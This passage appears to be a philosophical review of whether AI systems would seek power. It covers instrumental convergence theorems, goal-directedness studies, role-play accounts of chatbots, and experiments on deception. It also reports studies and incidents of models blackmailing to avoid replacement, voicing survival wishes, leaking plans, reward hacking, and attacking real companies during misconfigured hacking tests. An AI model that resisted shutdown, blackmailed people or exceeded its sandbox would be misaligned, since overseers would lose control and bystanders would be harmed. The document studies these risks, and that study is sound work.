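The argument assumes that a goal is not your own if it came from outside you. By that standard, the clerk has hardly any goals of her own and has never made a genuine decision. Her goal of getting this customer to Lisbon came from the customer, and her employer pays her to share it. She wants the wages partly because she gets hungry, which is a result of evolution, and she is polite to difficult people because her parents raised her that way. Dung concludes that an account of agency should be neutral about origins, allowing that evolution, design or some other process might produce an agent.

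Defenders of the argument can answer that evolution is not an agent and had no purpose in making us hungry, whereas a programmer imposes a purpose on a program. Jaeger would add that an organism's goal of staying alive comes from the way the organism itself is put together. This is a real difference between a clerk and a program, but it does not apply to the clerk's politeness, which her parents instilled deliberately. If parents raise a daughter to take over the family firm and she runs it with enthusiasm at forty, we do not usually say that the ambition still belongs to her parents.

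A better reply is that the clerk could have refused. She could have resigned, or told the customer that she would not help him skip bail. On this reply, a goal that others gave someone becomes their own when they can reflect on it and keep or reject it. That seems plausible, but it abandons the original argument, because it no longer matters where the goal came from. It also leaves open whether a machine's goals could be its own. A language-model agent can refuse a request and explain why. Defenders of the original argument will say that its developers trained it to refuse, and others will point out that somebody also taught the clerk that helping people skip bail is wrong.

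The philosopher Alfred Mele has a case that favours the defenders. A goddess assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, so that the man it grows into will perform a particular act thirty years later. He grows up normally, thinks the act over like anybody else and does it. Many people feel that he is not fully responsible, because someone else arranged for him to do it. If they are right, being deliberately designed by someone else can undermine a person's responsibility even when he is conscious and fully able to reflect. But he still performs the act, and if that act were poisoning a reservoir, the town would need protection from him whether or not we thought he acted freely.

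The argument also assumes that a machine's goals are the ones its makers had in mind. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants and gave us desires that used to lead to children, but with contraception we can now pursue those desires without having children. Training can go wrong in a similar way. Developers reinforce behaviour that scores well, and the system picks up tendencies that earned the score, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Häggström's chess program, for example, values rooks on the c-file, though nobody asked it to. In such cases the goal came from outside only in the sense that outsiders ran the process, and they may not have expected the result.

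A machine may pursue exactly the goal its owner intended by means the owner did not intend. Wiener warned that when machines act too fast for us to interfere, we had better be sure the purpose we put into them is the one we "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His warning did not assume that the bottle factory wanted anything for itself. Samuel's milder phrase for the same possibility is "subsidiary intentions". A trading program pursues one when it opens an account with a second broker after the first has cut it off. Its owner supplied the desire for profit, and a court might reasonably hold the owner liable. Even so, the first broker, who thought that closing the account would stop the trades, has a problem that the owner neither planned nor foresaw.

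## How much agency does the argument about power-seeking machines need?

The trading program opened a second account because it needed one to make a profit, and a program with quite a different goal might have needed one too. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a wide range of goals would lead capable machines to the same few means, and Bostrom later named this instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual ones: staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, and gaining resources, information and better ways of thinking. Most of them are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens. In Russell's example, a robot sent for coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

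The argument has five steps, and each uses a different property of the machine:

1. The machine has a final goal and selects actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal. This is functional agency.
2. For most final goals, it would help to keep running and to have more money, computing power and information. This step requires only that the goal takes some time and means to achieve.
3. The machine can work this out. It therefore needs a model of the world that includes itself, its resources and the people who might switch it off.
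4. It pursues these means whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. It must be able to compare a detour with getting on with the job, and must have no other goal that rules the detour out.
5. People need the same resources and may try to stop the machine, so it works against them and succeeds. This takes skill at things like strategy, persuasion and breaking into computers.

None of the steps mentions experience or ill will. The second is hard to deny, and most of the dispute is about the fourth. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) recall an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky imagined a machine that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis by turning the whole planet, including its people, into computers. According to Novaknown, Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. It did not try to take over the planet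 to do so. This is compatible with the argument, because a machine that can finish a job with the computers it already has gains little by seizing more. But it means that to predict what a machine will do, we need to know its goal, what it would lose by seizing more resources, and what else it cares about.

### What the objective leaves out

Russell's point about missing variables gives a reason to expect trouble at the fourth step even from a machine that has no concept of power. Some numbers for his kind of example, the chemical plant beside a river, show how small the incentive can be. Suppose the plant makes 100 tonnes a day, worth £1,000 a tonne, and each degree by which it heats the river adds a tenth of a tonne. The equipment can heat the river by up to 12 degrees. If T is the number of degrees, the value of a day's production is

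V = 1,000 × (100 + 0.1T) = 100,000 + 100T.

A program that maximises V sets T to 12. It kills the fish for an extra £1,200 a day, or 1.2%. If each degree were worth £1 instead of £100, the program would still choose 12, because nothing in its objective counts against heating the river. Mentioning the river in the objective may not be enough. If the designers charge the program £50 for each degree, V still rises with T and the program still chooses 12. If they charge £150, V falls with T and the program doesn't heat the river.

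Russell said only that this will happen often. If very warm water eventually damaged the machinery, the best setting would be somewhere in the middle. If the temperature made no difference to production, changing it would not help the program produce more.

The objective also leaves out people's ability to stop the plant. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that an inspector closes the plant until the next morning. The expected loss is two tonnes, or £2,000, which is more than the program gains by heating the river as far as it can. A program that could lower that chance, perhaps by falsifying the temperature readings, would score higher. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Russell writes that a capable system will protect its existence and acquire resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". A program that controls only a few valves can't protect itself this way,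 because nothing in its model represents the inspector.

### Four end states

Alexander Turner and his co-authors wanted a theorem instead of more examples. In the simplest case behind it, a machine can either shut down, which leads to one permanent end state, or stay on and later choose any of three others. It takes the option that leads to the end state it values most. We don't know its values, so we assign them at random in the same way to all four end states. Each is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better option in three cases out of four.

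This doesn't depend on how we draw the values. Take any four different numbers, such as 9, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. The 9 goes to shutdown in six of them and to one of the other states in the remaining 18. If staying on led to 999 end states instead of three, it would be best in 999 cases out of a thousand.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the value a machine could get from it, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of the three states the machine can reach by staying on is worth 3/4 on average. So staying on gives the machine more power, and is also the best choice for most goals.

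The general theorem covers *Markov decision processes*, models with a finite number of situations in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game Pac-Man, whose player has to avoid ghosts. They ignore the game's own scoring and consider every way of assigning rewards to its situations. Under most of these assignments, a player maximizing its long-run average reward should avoid dying immediately, even though most of the rewards look nothing like the real score.

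The theorem has several limits, most of which Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It describes optimal policies, the best possible ways of acting for a given reward, but trained systems are rarely optimal. It also assumes that the machine can see its whole situation, which is seldom true outside a game. "Most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, but designers do not pick rewards at random. Even in the model, seeking power is not always the best choice. In one small environment, the move that gives more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn rewards. Finally, the theorem does not show that a machine will take power away from people, which Turner and colleagues offer only as a conjecture.

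In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the first limit by proving similar results for any decision-maker that we can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as its goal. In the four-state case, suppose a clumsy machine reaches its favourite end state only half the time and otherwise ends up in one of the four at random. Averaged over all goals, it still stays on three times out of four.

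Trained systems raise a further difficulty because training does not simply make the reward the system's goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's argument that many goals would have led to good behaviour in training, and that a system that has learned one of them is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But it also reports Turner's later argument that trained systems do not optimise reward, and it leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

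### Carlsmith's three conditions

Which machines could act on such an incentive? The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives three conditions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022):

- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning* means using models of the world to work out plans that serve the system's objectives, and then carrying those plans out.
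- *Strategic awareness* means that those models are accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

Capability, planning and strategic awareness are all defined functionally. We can measure capability by results. For planning and strategic awareness, Carlsmith's standard is "actually this, or close enough to make no predictive difference". A system therefore counts as planning if treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour equally well, whatever is going on inside. The Alignment Newsletter's summary adds that a planner doesn't have to contain a literal planning algorithm, since human thought counts as planning and is probably not just such an algorithm. If Searle objected that the machine only z-plans, Carlsmith could accept that description without changing his forecast.

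The chess program and the chemical plant lack strategic awareness. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a strategically aware system can predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it uses that knowledge when it makes plans. A language model that can write a good essay about off switches meets only the first of these conditions. To test the second, an experimenter could give an agent a long task, mention that someone will switch it off halfway through, and see whether the plan changes.

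In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review the debate and state that the argument does not assume machines will become conscious, become persons or have humanlike beliefs and desires. They also describe ways for machines to become powerful without any one of them being exceptionally intelligent. Software is easy to copy, so many moderately capable systems might cooperate. People might also hand power over, or do the planning themselves and use a machine that has no goals.

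A machine that meets the three conditions is able to seek power, but it may not do so. Carlsmith's argument therefore needs further premises. One is that useful systems with safe goals will be much harder to build than systems that only look safe enough to use. According to Bales and colleagues, Carlsmith puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%.

### Useful things that nobody pursues

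In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that power would help a machine to the claim that the machine will pursue it. Something can be useful to an agent without being worth the trouble of getting it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is not trying to become one, because he would rather have the time. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to stop to gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

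Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, it is slightly more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, so it is seldom extreme, whereas a guaranteed outcome is more often the best available (and more often the worst). The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three actions, the agent's probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

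When one choice leads to another, Gallow finds that the agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires and towards actions that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. This is consistent with the four-state example, where the machine that stays on gets to choose again among three end states. If it had to commit at the start either to shutting down or to one particular alternative, the odds would be even. So Gallow and Turner agree that a random agent tends to keep its options open, but they differ on how often this means protecting itself or gaining power. For example, Gallow points out that getting rid of humans might reduce a machine's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

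Others have disputed individual items on the list. Bales and colleagues report an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that a machine might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. This denial conflicts with Gallow's second tendency. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin argues that Bostrom first needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal.

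The philosopher Tarsney is more sympathetic. He measures power by the range of *lotteries*, or sets of probabilities for different outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival is usually such a position, because a machine that stays on can either act or do nothing, while one that is off can only do nothing.

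Often, however, neither of two positions gives the agent every option the other does, and then we cannot say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one is certain to succeed in A but has only a 5/6 chance in B. An agent that wants one particular outcome has a 1/3 chance in A and a 1/2 chance in B. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, for every distribution of goals that treats the outcomes alike, which of two positions an agent is more likely to choose.

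The problem becomes less serious as the power an agent could gain increases. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have no reason to prefer another position, except for the effort and risk of gaining that much power. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about machines with a good chance at near-absolute power than about machines in a world full of rivals.

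### How much power would be enough?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who forecasts catastrophe has to show that machines will want enough power to disempower humanity permanently and will accept the consequences. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it cares somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

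Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, where a machine can move among many harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine such states and staying outside leads to three, then by the same arithmetic the machine should enter Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. Either this is right, and we can make most machines harmless by giving them a Dreamland, or a capable machine would see that the nine states are much the same and value them alike. In the second case, we were wrong to infer anything about shutdown from having represented it as a single state.

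This is a good reason not to treat three in four as an estimate for real machines. But Russell's example of the coffee robot doesn't depend on random goals. People build machines for particular tasks, and a machine that is switched off can finish very few of them. Bales and colleagues recommend studying the goals future systems are likely to have, and give the same advice to critics such as Gallow, who also assumes random desires.

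A machine's real goals may include scruples about how to achieve them. Russell imagines a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and which gives every living person tumours so that it can run its trials faster. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it, saying that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He takes this as evidence that language models understand instructions too well to carry them out so literally. The answer shows that the model can represent the objection but, as with the essay about off switches, not that the objection would still affect the model's plans halfway through a long task with a deadline.

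Training can also produce something like a desire for resources without any reasoning about power. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful. Bales and colleagues describe another experiment, in which an agent that had to gather apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields and kept doing so where there were no monsters. Both agents had acquired a habit, without working out that keys or shields were useful for other purposes. Such a habit could be a nuisance, but it would be much easier to defeat than a plan.

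### Does coherent choice lead to dangerous goals?

Some writers have tried to derive the first step from competence alone. Suppose a machine prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay £1 each time it can swap a drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea, pays for cocoa, then for coffee, then for tea again, and ends up with the same drink and £3 less. A competent machine would presumably avoid such losses. According to these *coherence arguments*, it will therefore behave like an *expected utility maximiser*, which gives every outcome a number and picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average, weighted by probability.

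Bales and colleagues report that Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have both disputed the link. A machine might, for instance, keep its odd preferences but refuse any series of swaps that would leave it with the same drink and less money.

Even if the link holds, it doesn't determine what the machine wants, because, as Tarsney notes, maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. A coherent machine could value being off above everything else, and it would switch itself off at the first opportunity. Another could care most about doing what its operator last told it to do. Coherence makes a machine better at getting what it wants, which is dangerous only if its goal is dangerous or gives it a reason to use dangerous means.

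Some experts doubt that capable machines need goals of this sort. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler, who argues that people can and should build advanced AI systems without them. Carlsmith replies that systems with goals are useful for complex tasks, so developers will either build them on purpose or get them as a by-product of training.

### How goal-directed are language models?

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness, meaning how far a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it is given. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind set models tasks that involve measuring and stacking virtual blocks. They tested the necessary skills separately, worked out how well each model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compared this with its actual performance. For example, a model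 that can average several rough measurements, but takes only one when it needs an accurate height, is not fully pursuing the goal. Most of the models fell short of what their skills allowed, and telling them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, also from 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested how persistently agents pursue a goal. They gave agents a goal and then pressured them towards competing goals over a long series of actions. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent.

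In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked whether models fail in a consistent direction, as a system with the wrong goal would, or in scattered ways that differ from one attempt to the next. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more scattered their failures became. In several experiments, larger models were more scattered than smaller ones. Scattered failures can still do a lot of damage, but they are accidents, and a machine that fails differently each time is not adapting to attempts to stop it.

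These results count against the view that current models are relentless maximisers. But the models tested are older than the agents that completed months of engineering work in 2026, which would be hard to do without sticking to a goal. The first two studies also gave the models their goals, and we can't infer from how persistently a model pursues an assigned goal whether it would seek power to achieve it.

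### What the argument needs

A machine can overcome a particular obstacle with fairly little agency. To open its second account, the trading program has to represent that its broker has cut it off, know that other brokers exist, and prefer the action that lets it trade again. It doesn't need a general understanding of power or a plan for next month. The first three steps cover most of what it needs, provided it has no rule or scruple against going to another broker.

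Taking power from humanity would require much more agency of the same kind. The machine would have to fully meet Carlsmith's three conditions. It would also have to keep to its goal through a long period in which seizing power brought no direct benefit, and the goal would have to be one that a modest amount of power could not achieve. An agent could score highly on Dung's scales of planning and efficacy and still have no goal beyond getting a cup of coffee. The drift and scattered failures that researchers have measured would hinder a takeover much more than they would hinder the trading program.

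Genuine agency might strengthen or weaken the argument, depending on the sense of agency. None of the five steps needs consciousness, but a machine that enjoyed existing or dreaded its end might resist shutdown even after finishing its work. The ability to reflect on goals might weaken the argument. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that machines would threaten humanity only if they had a richer intelligence that includes this ability, and that such machines would not keep a senseless goal. Bales and colleagues discuss this view and reply that some people in history threatened large parts of humanity without ever examining themselves in this way.

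A machine that values its survival only as a means to completing its task has no reason to resist being switched off once the task is complete. The coffee robot can therefore let its owner switch it off as soon as it has delivered the cup. But the trading program's task is to make a profit, which it never finishes doing, so its reason to resist remains.

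## Can a machine that is only playing a role do real harm?

The trading program resists being cut off because it needs an account to make a profit. A language model might resist simply because it is continuing a familiar story. The text it learned to write from includes novels and film scripts in which a computer fights back when people try to switch it off, and the model could imitate them without working out that staying on is useful.

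### Characters without an actor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose that we think of what a chatbot says as role-play. Before a conversation starts, the developer gives the model text, hidden from the user, that describes a character, usually a helpful and polite assistant, and may include sample dialogue. The model continues this text in whatever way its training makes likely, which is roughly how such a character would speak. The user's words are then added to the text, so the character can change during the conversation. In February 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened users with blackmail and claimed to be in love with them. On this view the users had led the model into well-known parts, such as the rejected lover, rather than uncovered its true self.

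A language model is more like an improviser who has not settled on a part than an actor who has learned one in advance. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. A person would pick one, but the chatbot need not, because it can give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits those answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and his co-authors accept that a model with private notes could write an object down and stick to it.

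They call the running model a *simulator* and the characters it produces *simulacra*. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but in their view the simulator has none, so it isn't using its characters to get what it wants. This lets them describe a machine's falsehoods without attributing intentions to it. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may insist that France are the champions. It is then playing an honest person whose knowledge is out of date. If a swindler instructs a model to sell overpriced cars, it plays a dishonest dealer. It will mislead one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each doesn't know.

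The buyers lose their money in either case, which is why Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from their own account. Bing's chatbot reportedly told one user that, if it had to choose between their survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". The remark could do little harm while the chatbot produced only text. But a model playing the same character could do real harm if it were able to send emails or make payments, because a payment made in character still moves real money. Shanahan and colleagues write that a model that role-plays an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a person facing a severe threat.

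It is also unclear what such a character would try to save. It might protect the computers it runs on, every running copy of the program, or only the present conversation, depending on what the script implies it is. Anyone trying to contain it would have to know which of these it was protecting.

Their account has two weaknesses as a guide to danger. First, it concerns *base models*, which have learned only to continue text, and they say it is unclear how well it describes models after further training. They cite an experiment in which some training on human feedback made models more likely to express a wish to survive. Second, it can explain anything a model does, because we can always say afterwards that the model was playing a character who would do that. To predict what a model will do, we would have to say beforehand which character it will play and what would make it switch to another.

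### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working as an agent does harm to reach its goal or avoid replacement. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known test, a model handling email at a fictional company learns from the messages that it is about to be replaced and that the person behind the decision is having an affair. The scenario leaves the model few options besides accepting replacement or threatening to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

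In another test, according to The Decoder, every model leaked confidential plans to a competitor in at least some runs, though one version of Claude did so in only 4%. In the most extreme test, the model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most of the models did. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived". Telling the models not to do things such as jeopardise human safety or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the harmful choices but did not end them.

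Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often in runs where it wrote that the situation was real than in runs where it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious story, since it should then have blackmailed most when it recognised the story as fiction. But the difference does not show that the model's view of its situation caused its choice. The runs were grouped by the model's own remarks, and whatever led it to write "this may be a test" could also have led it to behave well. Such remarks are also hard to interpret. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that models often mention a possible test and later reason confidently as if the deployment were real.

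Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real work usually offers other ways out. A member of the company's alignment team said the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a legitimate purpose, but a scene written to alarm people is a poor basis for estimating how often the behaviour will occur.

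A model can learn to pass the blackmail test without becoming reliable in other situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that agentic misalignment was one of several problems that surfaced while Anthropic was training the Claude 4 models. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have stopped blackmailing in these tests and achieve perfect scores. Yet Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four new kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

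### Chimpanzees and actors

In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists thought they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and a gorilla called Koko learned over a thousand signs. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. But when he recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's famous sentence of 16 signs was a string of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for this research ran out.

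Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see the same faults in research on AI *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want a system to have. In their view, researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, rarely say what would count as scheming, and describe results in language that assumes intentions. In one popular anecdote, the language model GPT-4 hires a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lies to him by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story often don't mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

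They make a similar complaint about the blackmail test. Its designers blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure, much as Nim's trainers had cued his signs. The threatening scenario may also make an ordinary result look alarming. A model told both to finish its sums and to shut itself down will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. Researchers could give a model equally conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, and if it wavered just as much, nobody would report it as a threat to humanity.

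Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. When his character kneecaps a rival, we learn nothing about what the actor himself wants or how he will behave outside the play.

They are right that we can infer very little from the blackmail rates about how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone. They are less convincing when they suggest that such models may only be following instructions, because some of Anthropic's models did harm after being explicitly told not to. They also argue that a model that can scheme but isn't inclined to is less dangerous than one that is inclined to, since people can instruct an obedient model to behave. That helps only if the person giving the instructions means well and has thought of everything that matters.

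The comparison with an actor also overlooks that actors are safe partly because they know where the stage ends and that the gun is a prop. A language-model agent has only the text it receives to go on, and that text could be the same whether it comes from a simulation or a working computer.

### Two coins that lie

How could we tell a machine that deceives people from one whose output merely looks deceptive? Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, starts with a system that does nothing but toss two coins. The first decides whether it says that it will trade on insider information, and the second whether it says that it will admit this to the user. If both coins are fair, there are four equally likely results:

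| Trade on the information? | Admit it? | Chance | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | Will | 1/4 | Openly dishonest trading |
| Will | Will not | 1/4 | Deceit |
| Will not | Will | 1/4 | A false confession |
| Will not | Will not | 1/4 | Honest conduct |

Anyone who judges only by the result will call this system deceitful a quarter of the time. If the coins are weighted so that each gives the guilty answer nine times in ten, the system will seem deceitful in 81% of runs (0.9 × 0.9). But it still has no interest in what the user believes, and the idea of hiding a trade came entirely from the person who wrote the two sentences.

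Shkolnikov separates four things an experimenter might confuse: a deceptive output, a preference for that output, a preference that depends on the benefit of deceiving, and the origin of the goal behind it. Experiments with two openly available models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, tested these distinctions.

A model's output can differ from its preference because a random draw picks each word. The models read an equipment log and answered a yes-or-no question about it, and Shkolnikov measured which answer each model scored higher before the draw. When the draw could produce the false answer, about one answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model had scored the true answer higher. It is also a mistake to treat a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it made the choice earlier. When Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly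 and reply only "DONE", every run contained the same text, so no run could contain a choice of its own. The models still named an option when he asked, much as the chatbot does in twenty questions. When the text itself fixed a secret choice, they reported that choice with about 99.9% probability.

A preference for a falsehood may also have nothing to do with its benefits. Shkolnikov counts a model's preference for only the beneficial falsehoods as some evidence of deceit. The weighted coins show that this is not enough. Because of their weighting, they produce an answer that hides a real trade nine times in ten, but one that confesses to an imaginary trade only one time in ten. A better test is to change what the listener knows. If the user has already heard about the trade, lying about it is pointless, but the second coin's odds stay the same.

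Language models do respond to such a change. In one experiment, language models played a trading system called Alpha that had acted on a secret tip and had to report to its manager, Amy. The models' preference for hiding the tip was higher when Amy did not already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, shrinking to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen when the question was worded negatively.

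This third distinction matters most for safety. A system that hides information only from people who don't already have it may look honest to an inspector who knows the answers, whereas one that lies at random will eventually lie to someone who can catch it.

Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the goal of maximising returns. This made the models more inclined to hide the tip, even when hiding it would forfeit the gains. For Gemma, the goal raised the preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment paid and by 3 when it cost money. So the models were partly behaving as a greedy trader typically does, and not just doing what would make money. The result is exploratory because the models did not represent the payoffs reliably, but it suggests a practical difference between playing a character and pursuing that character's goal. If a model is only following a script, changing the script might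 stop it even if changing the incentives does not.

Shkolnikov compared a model that had only a goal and a motive for concealment with one that was also told explicitly how to mislead Amy. The instructions raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The models therefore did not supply the whole strategy themselves, and any part they did supply might have come from their training. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive goal that belongs to a model itself. That may well be true, but a goal that comes from outside can probably still be one's own, as with the travel clerk's good manners.

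### Training a bad character

A role set by a prompt disappears when the prompt changes, but training can make a role more lasting. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Yet the trained model gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no harmful answers to the same questions.

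The most informative part of the study was a control, in which Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a computer security class. That model did not turn broadly harmful. Since the code was the same, the difference came from the kind of character who would supply it. An assistant who secretly gives people dangerous code is a bad character, and the first model seems to have learned to play that character in other situations too. Summerfield and colleagues criticise much of the research in this area, but they single out this study for how carefully it tested when the behaviour carries over.

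In a later paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model and found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger after such training. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made the badly trained model give fewer. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

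Learning to cheat may have a similar effect. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. In a simulated exercise that no one could complete honestly, this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models in the same test did so.

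These results support the idea that models play characters, but they also make it less reassuring that a model is only playing one. If a person were cruel in every conversation, few people would accept the excuse that it was just a part. When training has made a character the model's usual one, we can predict the model's behaviour from that character, much as we predict a person's behaviour from their disposition. Training on a few thousand pieces of bad code can produce such a character by accident, so the model's makers may not know that it is there.

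### The exercise that was real

In 2026 several models acted out a fictional attack on real computers. AI companies test hacking ability with *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of information. For four of these exercises, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had in fact left them connected. In September Anthropic described the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*:

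- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and through one of them the model got into a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked the company, and in the worst of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
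- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for others and broke into a real company's systems, but stopped after recognising the company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then broke into a machine belonging to somebody else.

The first three incidents came to light in July, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had apparently assumed that everything they found was part of the evaluation. By September the company had changed its view, and it wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them.

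Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then reasoned that the internet it was using was probably simulated. To check this reasoning, researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions.

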